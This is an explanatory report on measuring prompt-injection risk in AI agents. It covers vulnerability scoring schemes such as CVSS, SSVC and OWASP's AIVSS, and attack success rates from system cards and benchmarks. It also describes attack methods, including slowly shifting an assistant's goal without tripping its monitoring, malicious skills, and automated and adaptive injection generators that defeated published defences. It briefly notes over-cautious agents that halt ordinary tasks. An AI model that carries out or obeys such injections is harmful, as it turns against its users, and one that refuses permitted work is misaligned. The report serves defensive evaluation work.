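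FIRST agrees with them about risk, and its *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". Its defence is that the base score was only meant as a starting point. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes it as a common baseline that deployers should refine with threat information and details of their own systems. The law firm could then mark confidentiality as especially important, and the shop could mark it as unimportant.

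That is a fair defence of the design, but it depends on deployers completing the score. The NVD supplies only base metrics, so deployers must find or choose all the others. At the rate new CVE records now appear, few security teams could do this by hand for every flaw that might affect them. FIRST has also made its own message less clear by promising in its guide for deployers that a fully refined score will give them "a risk estimate".

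The complaint about the formula is that it does arithmetic on ranked categories. High is worse than Low, but the ranking does not show by how much. Version 3.1 assigns None, Low and High the values 0, 0.22 and 0.56, which makes a high loss of confidentiality about two and a half times as bad as a low one. The specification gives no explicit reason for that ratio, for the constants in the equations, or for raising one term to the 15th power.

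Mell and colleagues describe how the CVSS formula was developed. In 2014 and 2015, members of the group that maintains CVSS described some real vulnerabilities with the eight metrics and sorted them into five levels of severity. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each vulnerability in the right range. The metrics allow 2,592 combinations of values, and the members had rated only a small number of them, so the equation had to score the rest. It could not match even the rated ones exactly, so the specification allows for a deviation of up to 0.5 points. The group never published the data behind that figure.

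The same study, which Spring co-led, contains the best evidence in the formula's favour. Mell and colleagues took the 66 combinations of metric values that cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD, and asked 12 experts from the CVSS group to compare these in pairs and rate the difference in severity. The researchers merged the answers into a single ranking with a voting procedure, then looked for the scores closest to the official ones that fitted this ranking. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

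So the equation reproduces its maintainers' opinions quite faithfully, but the study didn't address whether those opinions match the harm that vulnerabilities do. The experts also started from finished sets of metric values. In practice someone has to look at a flaw and choose the values, and that step produces much larger differences. The 1.8-point gap over EchoLeak is nearly 14 times the average error that Mell and colleagues found in the formula.

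Wunder and colleagues studied that step in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024). The 196 CVSS users they surveyed rated several metrics inconsistently, even for some of the most common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave a different severity rating to vulnerabilities they had already rated in the main study. This is harder to excuse than disagreement between organisations, because the same people were rating the same vulnerabilities. Most participants knew about the problems with CVSS and still considered it useful.

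The NVD's own checks also show differences between its analysts' metric values and those of the organisations that submit records. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 10/08/2025* (2025) covers 40 records from VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns CVE identifiers. Each record has eight metrics, and 211 of the 320 values matched (65.9%). About two weeks later, the match rate in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 10/24/2025* (2025) was 65.3%.

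Some of these mismatches come from differing conventions. For CVE-2025-2320, VulDB rated the loss of confidentiality as Low. The NVD's analysts assume the worst case when a record lists no limiting factors, so they changed the rating to High. VulDB may have had more information, or it may have guessed. For a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network without help from a user, raising the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability from Low to High increases the score from 7.3 to 9.8.

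The complaint about raters should worry readers of system cards most. Critics of the formula can recalculate a score if they have the metric values, but recalculating doesn't help much when two experts disagree about where an agent's boundaries are.

### EPSS, the exploited list and SSVC

CVSS base scores don't include the likelihood of an attack, so other schemes try to estimate it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, estimates each day the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity against a vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to GCVE, EchoLeak's estimate on 16 November 2026 was 7.17%, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities.

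The 7% EPSS estimate is a forecast of attempts to exploit EchoLeak, whether or not they succeed. People keep trying old attacks, but Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers some 17 months earlier, so any attempt that week should have failed. A bank that took 7% as its chance of losing data to EchoLeak would be badly wrong. CVE-2025-53774, the Copilot flaw with a score of 7.5, had an EPSS estimate of only 0.59% in July 2026, according to STAR Labs.

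CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes a more direct approach. Its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list covers flaws that attackers are known to have used, each with an instruction and a deadline. One entry, republished by GCVE, concerns CVE-2025-32975, a flaw in a Quest system for managing computers that could let attackers impersonate users without a password. The entry, dated 20 April 2026, gave users until 4 May to follow the vendor's instructions, or to stop using the product if there was no mitigation.

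Being on the list is strong evidence that a flaw matters, but the list suits agents poorly. CISA adds only flaws that have a CVE identifier and a clear remedy, and a model's general tendency to obey injected text has neither. CISA also requires evidence of an attack, and a hijacked agent, like the one in the inbox example, may leave its user with no such evidence. If agent flaws were missing from such a list, that would therefore be weak evidence that nobody exploits them.

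Spring and his colleagues at CERT/CC proposed replacing the number with a decision tree, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The user answers a few questions about a flaw and arrives at an action. In CISA's version, the questions cover whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attacker would gain, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and to public well-being. The outcomes range from "track", meaning the flaw can wait for the normal update cycle, to "act", meaning senior staff should get involved at once.

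CISA has answered the questions about EchoLeak that don't depend on the deployer. It recorded no exploitation, judged that the attack can be automated and rated the technical impact "total". A hospital that used Copilot to handle patient records and a company that used it to tidy slides could start from these answers and still choose different actions. Two people who disagree can also see which question they answered differently, without having to work it out from a single score.

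SSVC still depends on human judgment. The record's change history shows that CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact "partial" and changed it to "total" within three days, the largest change possible on a scale with only two values. SSVC and CVSS are also compatible. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* rewrites the rating scheme of CVSS version 4.0 as a series of decision tables, which is possible because version 4.0 relies more on sorting flaws into sets than on equations.

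### AIVSS, a score made for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. It presented a draft in November 2025 and expected to finish version 1.0 in 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). Huang (2026) announced version 0.8, the one on OWASP's website, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

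An agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw worse. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, understand the results and email them to a competitor.

An assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and then rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. For autonomy, an agent gets 0 if a person approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks, and 1 if it acts alone in live systems. The formula has two steps:

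- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

OWASP works through ten examples. In one of them, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant through conversation, until it gives inaccurate answers without setting off any monitoring. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the damage small. OWASP rates the ten factors like this:

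| Factor | Rating | OWASP's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | It acts alone, but the attacker must keep the conversation going |
| Tools | 0 | No outside tools are involved |
| Natural language | 1 | The whole attack works through language |
| Context | 1 | The assistant draws on the whole conversation |
| Non-determinism | 1 | Its replies vary a great deal |
| Opacity | 1 | Monitoring can't see the goal shift |
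| Memory | 1 | The attacker can work across several sessions |
| Changing identity | 0 | It doesn't switch roles or accounts |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 1 | It updates its own goal |

The sum is 6.5. Assuming a demonstration of the attack exists, the uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1. The rating rises from "low" to "high" almost entirely because of the kind of system the flaw is in.

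When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises deployers to restrict the agent, for example by limiting its memory or requiring more human approval, rather than rely on fixing the original flaw. This advice is useful for prompt injection, which nobody can patch completely. CVSS can account for a deployer's environment, but it has no metrics for an agent's memory or autonomy, both of which a deployer can change.

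AIVSS inherits most of the problems of CVSS, however, and does more arithmetic on ranked categories. Half a point for autonomy counts the same as half a point for opacity, but OWASP offers no evidence that they are equally dangerous. The formula also subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder, which makes sense only if a one-point gap means the same thing anywhere on the scale. OWASP itself warns that the gap between 5.0 and 6.0 doesn't mean the same as the gap between 9.0 and 10.0, and tells users not to average scores.

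Assessors will also disagree about the factors, and their disagreements change the final score more when the CVSS score is low. In the assistant example, OWASP gives a full point for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. But OWASP's own definitions give a full point only to agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and 0.5 to agents that can change only their prompts or settings. With a rating of 0.5, the final score would be 6.7, and the flaw would be "medium". If the CVSS score were 9.4, the same half point would change the final score by only about 0.03.

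The AIVSS scores of the ten worked examples also bunch together near the top of the scale. They run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are critical. The CVSS scores for the same examples run from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are critical. All ten examples assume that the deployer has no effective safeguards, so real scores should often be lower. Still, the AIVSS scores would be less useful than the CVSS scores to a deployer deciding which problem to fix first.

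Even strong, well-tested safeguards can cut a score by no more than a third, because OWASP judges that they can never remove all of an agent's risk. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. For now, a company that had all but eliminated the attack on the assistant would still get a 4.7, more than twice the CVSS score it started with, unless it also reduced the factors.

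AIVSS, like CVSS, also omits the success rate. Its closest factor is non-determinism, which OWASP defines as variation in what an agent does when given identical inputs. Read literally, an agent that obeys a malicious email every time could get a lower rating on this factor than one that obeys it half the time, because its behavior varies less. An assessor would have nowhere to enter the figures from the Opus 5 system card.

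AIVSS may prove more useful as a checklist than as a score. A deployer who has answered its ten questions knows what the agent can do without approval, what it remembers and what it can reach. Adding up the answers discards most of that information. OWASP seems interested in an alternative to scoring too, since it is also working on an SSVC-style decision tree for agents. Nobody can calculate an AIVSS score for EchoLeak from the two scores in its public record, because both use CVSS 3.1 and AIVSS accepts only CVSS 4.0.

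### Rating the same threats under two schemes

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring the same threats in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people share online to give AI agents new abilities. A malicious skill can carry its attack in plain English, where a conventional scanner won't find it. A language model read each skill and rated it under CVSS 4.0 and under the paper's own scheme, the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS).

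SARS rates a skill from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: how easily someone can redirect its instructions, how sensitive its data is, whether its actions can be undone, how far harm could spread, and how much more dangerous it becomes when combined with other skills. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a score out of 10.

In a set of 100 skills, 78 of them known to be malicious, CVSS and SARS scores differed most for skills that exposed data. These skills averaged 1.84 (low) under CVSS, while their average ratings on the five SARS dimensions give a score of about 5.1 (medium). Prompt injection skills averaged 3.57 under CVSS and about 5.7 under SARS. Hossain and colleagues argue that CVSS misses dangers in a skill's instructions rather than its code, and these results fit that explanation.

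SARS can also give lower scores than CVSS. In the researchers' larger collection of 1,299 evaluations, 164 skills were rated high or critical under CVSS and 48 under SARS. A skill that controls a Windows desktop scored the maximum of 10.0 under CVSS and 8.0 under SARS. Part of its CVSS rating looks doubtful, because the model recorded that attackers were already exploiting the skill, although the model had only read the skill's files.

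The choice of rater made as much difference as the choice of scheme. When Hossain and colleagues gave the 100 skills to four language models, the average SARS score ranged from 1.74 with Mixtral-8x7B to 5.57 with a small Llama model, and the share of skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%. These are older and fairly small models, and stronger ones might agree more closely. But all four received the same precise rubric, and their scores were still inconsistent.

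The weights mattered much less. For skills that tamper with an agent's memory, replacing the chosen weights with equal ones only lowered the average from 6.65 to 6.59. Hossain and colleagues take this as a sign that their ranking is robust, and explain that the five ratings tend to rise and fall together. If so, the five dimensions partly measure the same thing. The same could be true of the ten factors in AIVSS, since a highly autonomous agent will often also have powerful tools and a long memory.

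Hossain and colleagues published the CVSS and SARS scores side by side because a skill that scores low on one and high on the other is often the most interesting kind. A security team can investigate that disagreement. Averaging the scores would have hidden it, since a skill with 2 and 8 would have looked the same as one with 5 and 5.

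## What an attack success rate measures

CVSS and AIVSS leave out how often attacks work, which developers report as an attack success rate. The term covers at least three quantities, and in one of Anthropic's tests the largest is nearly sixty times the smallest.

### One test, several headlines

The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The per-scenario rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. A scenario is one fixed situation, such as an agent summarising a shared document that contains the attacker's text. The k-attempt rate is the estimated probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts, where the tester chooses k.

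If every scenario gets 200 attempts, the k-attempt rate equals the per-attempt rate when k = 1 and the per-scenario rate when k = 200.

The choice of rate also changes how large an improvement looks. In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports 7.03% and 23 scenarios for Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate per attempt was therefore 92% lower for the newer model, while the number of scenarios with a successful attack was 43% lower.

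A per-scenario rate means little without the number of attempts, because it can only rise as the attacker keeps trying. The rate for Opus 5 was nearly four times as high in the coding test (32.5%) as in the browser test (8.5%, or 11 of 129 scenarios), but the attacker had 200 attempts at each coding scenario and only ten at each browser scenario. Per attempt, the browser attacks worked more than six times as often. The two tests also used different attacks, so neither comparison is good evidence of whether coding or browsing is safer.

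### From one attempt to two hundred

There is a standard formula for getting from a per-attempt rate to a k-attempt rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the Opus 5 coding test, p is 0.0056 and k is 200. Since 0.9944^200 is about 0.33, the formula gives a 67% chance of breaking any given scenario. That would be about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13.

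The table compares Anthropic's results for Opus 5 with what the formula predicts. The counts of successful attempts are calculated from the published percentages. The filter is the one that inspects what the agent's tools return.

| Test | Extended reasoning | Filter | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | On | Off | 45 of 8,000 (0.56%) | 13 of 40 | 27 |
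| Coding | Off | Off | 33 of 8,000 (0.41%) | 8 of 40 | 22 |
| Coding | On | On | 14 of 8,000 (0.18%) | 4 of 40 | 12 |
| Coding | Off | On | 14 of 8,000 (0.18%) | 4 of 40 | 12 |
| Computer use | On | Off | 15 of 2,800 (0.54%) | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Computer use | Off | Off | 11 of 2,800 (0.39%) | 1 of 14 | 8 |
| Computer use | On | On | 7 of 2,800 (0.25%) | 1 of 14 | 6 |
| Computer use | Off | On | 12 of 2,800 (0.43%) | 1 of 14 | 8 |

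The prediction is too high in every row because the formula assumes that all scenarios are equally easy to break, when some are easier than others. Repeated successes in the same scenario raise the per-attempt rate but not the number of broken scenarios. In the first row, the 13 broken scenarios averaged about 3.5 successes each, which is 1.7% of the attempts on them and three times the overall rate. The browser successes were even more concentrated. About 43% of attempts on the 11 broken scenarios worked, so an attacker facing one of them would need only two or three tries on average.

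The formula also assumes the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from failures will do better on later attempts, and one who keeps resending the same failed text will do worse.

Results from an earlier model show how far off the formula can be. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a desktop, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same odds of success, the attacker would have reached that rate by the eighth. The 78.6% figure equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later desktop test had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test had the same number, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios.

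A better method is to calculate, for each scenario, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from its 200 include at least one success, and then average those chances over all the scenarios. This requires the number of successes in each scenario, but Anthropic publishes only totals for the coding test.

### One weak scenario out of fourteen

In the computer-use test, the agent operates a desktop through its graphical interface. The totals are enough to work out the rate for each scenario, because all the successful attacks on each version of Opus 5 came in a single scenario. With extended reasoning on and the filter off, 15 of the 200 attempts in that scenario succeeded, or 7.5%, and none of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 did. The average across all 14 scenarios is 0.54%, which is not the success rate of any one of them.

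Suppose an insurance company's agent does work much like the weak scenario. At 7.5% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of getting in after nine tries. At the headline rate of 0.54%, that would take about 129 tries. Turning on the filter lowers the weak scenario's rate to 3.5%, which raises the number of tries from nine to about 20. For a company whose work resembles one of the other 13 scenarios, 0.54% probably overstates the danger.

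Neither company can tell which position it is in, because Anthropic doesn't say what the agent was doing in the weak scenario. A one-line description of the task would help a deployer more than extra precision in the average.

Most deployers use agents for several kinds of tasks, and might reasonably weight the rates by how common each task is. If a tenth of the attacks on a company arrived during work like the weak scenario, and the rest during work like the others, about 0.75% would succeed. This weighting works only if the attacker doesn't target particular tasks. An attacker who discovers the weak task will direct every attack at it, and the relevant figure is then 7.5% again.

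### Margins of error

Any rate from a limited test is an estimate. If the test were repeated 100 times and a 95% confidence interval calculated each time, about 95 of the intervals would include the true rate. For 13 broken scenarios out of 40, the interval runs from about 19% to 49%. For Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model with 7 broken scenarios out of the same 40, it runs from about 7% to 33%.

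The two intervals overlap a good deal, but that doesn't settle whether Sonnet 5 is more secure. Both models faced the same scenarios, so a better comparison uses only the scenarios that one model lost and the other didn't. If Opus 5 lost all seven that Sonnet 5 lost, plus six more, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If the models lost different scenarios, the split would be 13 to 7, and one at least that uneven would arise by chance about 26% of the time. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth without the results for each scenario.

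A worse mistake with per-attempt rates is to treat 2,800 attempts as 2,800 separate pieces of evidence. For the computer-use test, that gives an interval of 0.3% to 0.9%, which is too narrow. If Anthropic had picked another strong scenario in place of the weak one, the rate would have been zero, and if it had picked a second weak one, the rate would have been about 1.1%. Both are outside the interval. The effective sample size is much closer to 14 than to 2,800, and finding one weak scenario in 14 is compatible with anything from 0.2% to 34% of such scenarios being weak.

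Anthropic gives no margins of error in its coding, computer-use and browser tables, and it warns in the notes under them that the best scores are in bold without regard to the margin of error. It could have included the margins, because the same system card gives a result on election-related conversations as 91%, plus or minus 4%. Anthropic does point out that one apparent change in the computer-use test, from 11 successes to 12 with the filter on, is indistinguishable from noise.

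For the Mythos 5 model, turning on the filter in the coding test reduced the per-attempt rate from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. This is a stranger result, and it gets no comment. A filter that flags suspicious text should not make more scenarios vulnerable, so much of the rise is probably chance. Still, someone could cite the per-attempt rate to argue that the filter helps, or the scenario count to argue that it hurts.

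### What a zero shows

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. If the true share of breakable scenarios were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^129. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 2.3%. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a true share from zero to about 2.3%.

When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of trials approximates the upper limit on the success rate. For 129 trials, that gives 2.3%. A developer who wanted to claim a rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 scenarios without a single success. The limit applies only to scenarios that someone attacks ten times, as in the test. Attackers who try more times might succeed more often.

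With the same safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in one browser scenario, which is compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 3.6%. The difference between zero and one is therefore no evidence that the newer model is safer with these safeguards, although the results without safeguards suggest that it is.

The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with safeguards on, under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A test of that size could miss a 2% failure rate, so it can't establish that the problem is solved. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios.

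Confidence limits account only for chance variation in the sample. They hold only if future attacks and scenarios resemble the ones in the test. Anthropic took some care over this by keeping the browser environments out of training and using attacks from professional red-teamers, whose job is to break systems. But the sample can't include techniques that haven't been invented yet.

A 0% attack success rate in one test does not show that a developer's agents will resist attacks in later tests. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By July, 7.03% of attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in Anthropic's coding test, and attacks succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios. The model may have got worse, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios would explain the change more easily.

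### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A person or an automated grader has to classify each attempt as a success or a failure. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside the environment checks whether the injection worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also scores each finished run yes or no, according to whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

Programs are consistent and cheap, and they work well when the attacker's goal leaves a clear trace, such as a sent email or a deleted file. But they can miss outcomes that the programmer didn't expect. If the attacker wanted a document emailed to one address and the agent posted it on a public page, a simple check of the outbox would count the attack as a failure. A person would recognise the leak, but few companies will pay people to read 8,000 transcripts. Language models can read all of them, but they make some mistakes.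 The transcripts also contain the attacker's text, which might mislead the model judging them as well as the agent.

A judge's errors matter most when successes are rare. In the coding test, a judge that wrongly counted 1% of failed attacks as successes would add about 80 false successes to the 45 real ones, raising the per-attempt rate from 0.56% to nearly 1.6%. The per-scenario rate would be close to useless, because a single false success is enough to make a scenario appear broken. A scenario that had resisted all 200 attempts would still have an 87% chance of at least one false success.

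False successes are fairly easy to correct, since a person can read the hundred or so transcripts that the judge flagged as successes. Missed successes are harder to find among nearly 8,000 apparent failures. Anthropic says that a program judged the browser test, but doesn't say who or what judged the coding and computer-use tests.

An attack success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Anthropic chose browser environments in which the agent always sees the attack. If the agent had opened the malicious page in only half of the attempts, the rate would have been about half as high, even though the model was just as easy to hijack.

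An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it stops work whenever it reads something suspicious, which makes it hard to hijack but not much use. He et al. therefore measure how often an agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack. After they trained one small Llama model to resist injections, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%, a drop that an attack success rate alone would not show.

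### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

A test with thousands of attacks is less thorough than it sounds if many of the attacks are near-duplicates. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, raises this doubt about vendors who advertise how many successful attacks they have tested their agents against. The article reports on experiments by He and colleagues, who studied the attacks that developers collect to train their agents.

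In one comparison, two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. Each tool trains a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for successful ones. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33% and produced 4,282.

The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that were not used in training either one. The most effective method succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy. Zorz notes that simple attacks had already succeeded on these 40 tasks against the unprotected model. The rates therefore don't show how often such agents fail in general.

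He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different training method and with a Llama model. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but apart from the gap of eight tasks, the differences were only one or two tasks: 11 against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6 in the other direction. This is weak evidence that a bigger collection can make a worse defence.

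Their evidence that the tools reuse the same techniques is better. A language model described how each successful attack redirected the agent, and an algorithm reduced these descriptions to a short dictionary of techniques. Another model then rated how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool had kept discovering relevant techniques, its rating should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or declined after the early stages. The researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward for techniques missing from its dictionary, reached about 0.60.

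They designed the measure themselves, and it depends on a model's judgment, so the exact values deserve some caution. But the repetition has an obvious explanation, which is that both existing tools encourage variety in the text rather than in the technique. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could meet the variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words while still using the same trick.

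The experiments were about training data, but the same problem should affect tests. Suppose an agent resists 1,000 attacks, made up of 20 techniques with 50 wordings each. The upper limit on the true success rate is 0.3% if the attacks are treated as 1,000 independent trials, but about 14% if they are treated as 20. The right answer is probably in between, because rewording an attack sometimes makes it work.

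Duplicates can also raise the rate. If one of the 20 techniques always works and the rest never do, the attack success rate is 5% when each technique has the same number of attacks. If 500 of the 1,000 attacks are versions of the working technique, the rate is 50% for the same agent. Anthropic removed duplicates before choosing the attacks for the Gray Swan benchmark, an externally built test that it also reports, but doesn't explain what it counted as a duplicate. Even a rough count of distinct techniques would be more informative than the number of attacks.

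### Robustness scores and verbal claims

Some evaluations report robustness instead of attack success, usually as 100% minus the success rate, so higher is better. For the coding test, the success rates of 0.56% for Opus 5 and 7.03% for Opus 4.8 become robustness scores of 99.44% and 92.97%. These scores look fairly similar, although attacks on Opus 4.8 worked more than 12 times as often. A robustness score also needs a unit, since the score for Opus 5 is 67.5% when counted by scenario.

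Lower scores are better in the Opus 5 card's prompt injection tables, but higher scores are better in the tables a few pages earlier, which show how often the model refused malicious requests. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of harmful computer-use tasks. The user made the malicious requests in that test, so the figure doesn't measure how the model responds when a stranger hides instructions in a web page.

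A verbal summary can leave out even more than a converted number does. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". That was true in the computer-use test and the Gray Swan benchmark, but Sonnet 5 had the lower rate in the coding test (0.31% of attempts) and in the browser test without safeguards, where attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5. The system card makes the narrower claim that Opus 5 is the most robust model in the Opus class.

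Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same day, calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", without mentioning that the two models may have done about equally well on some of the tests.

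## The attacker, the channel and the test set

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that, without added safeguards, attackers hijacked Claude Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts when the model was coding and in 29.7% when it was browsing the web. The two tests differed in the surface, which is the kind of environment an agent works in, such as coding, browsing or operating a desktop. They also differed in who attacked and how.

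A channel is the route by which an attacker's text reaches the agent, and it is narrower than a surface. A coding agent might read a stranger's text in a code comment, a configuration file or a bug report, and attacks may work far better through one of these than another.

### Coding, desktop and browser

Anthropic tested four models on three surfaces. These are the per-attempt rates with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards:

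| Model | Coding | Desktop | Browser | Browser rate ÷ coding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 4.5 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 66 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 6.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 3 |

The last column ranges from 3 to 66, but it would be roughly constant if browsing simply made agents easier to hijack. Sonnet 5 was easier to hijack on a desktop than in a browser.

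Gray Swan's automated tool, Shade, made the 200 attempts at each coding and desktop scenario, while professional red-teamers made the ten at each browser scenario. The red-teamers' carefully written attacks may well succeed more often per attempt than Shade's, many of which are experiments.

A stronger attacker can produce a gap as large as the one for Mythos 5 even when the surface stays the same. In its system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the rate for Sonnet 5 rose about 65-fold, from 0.3% to 19.47%, when a stronger version of Shade attacked the same 40 coding scenarios.

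A public competition from early 2026 allows a fairer comparison, because the same pool of people attacked every surface. They succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a desktop and 2.51% on coding agents. The highest rate is less than twice the lowest, so the surface probably explains only a small part of the 66-fold gap. However, the competition had no separate category for browsing agents, which may be more vulnerable than any of these.

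Even the ranking of surfaces by vulnerability changes from test to test. Tool use was the weakest surface in this competition. On a benchmark built from it and later competitions, the estimated chance of hijacking Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts was zero in tool use, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% on desktop tasks.

In June, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. A deployer who chose it because of that result and ran it in a browser without safeguards would have had one of the two easiest models in the table to hijack.

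### Email, documents and group chats

LivePI, a benchmark with results from May 2026, separates some of its results by channel. The figures below come from the leaderboard site Wizwand, specifically its table *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* and the matching tables for email, local documents and the whole benchmark.

| Model | Email (50 cases) | Local documents (50 cases) | Group chat (15 cases) | Whole benchmark |
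|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 100% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 100% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 100% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 100% | 29.6% |

Every group-chat attack worked on every model. With only 15 cases, a model's true rate could be as low as about 80%, but that would still be far above the rates for the other two channels. The leaderboard doesn't describe the attacks, so we can only guess why they worked. An agent in a group chat is probably supposed to take requests from the people in it, which would make a stranger's message hard to tell from a legitimate one.

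Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate on both email and documents, but the order of the other models depends on the channel. GLM-5 matched Kimi K2.5 on email but had the worst result of the five on documents. The last column, where GPT-5.3-Codex looks slightly safer than GLM-5, could mislead a company that wants an agent only to sort email, because GPT-5.3-Codex's rate on email was more than three times GLM-5's.

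OpenAI's results show a similar contrast between direct attacks, which the user types, and indirect ones, which arrive in text from third parties. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna, did slightly better on the indirect attacks, failing on 3.32% and 2.94%. The order was reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the failure rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

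### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

A description of a test attacker has to cover what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get and whether they can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. An attacker may see the model's complete internals, its replies and the scores it gave to possible outputs, or only its replies. Someone who plants text in an email often can't see even the replies, because the agent sends them to its user.

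An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the system does, whereas a static test runs through a fixed list of attacks. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers learned years ago that defences tested only on fixed or weak attacks tend to fail soon after publication. Nasr and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that people working on language models had forgotten this lesson.

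To show this, they took 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each one with a method they expected to work. In their automated methods, a program proposes attacks, scores the model's responses and uses the most promising attacks to write the next batch. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

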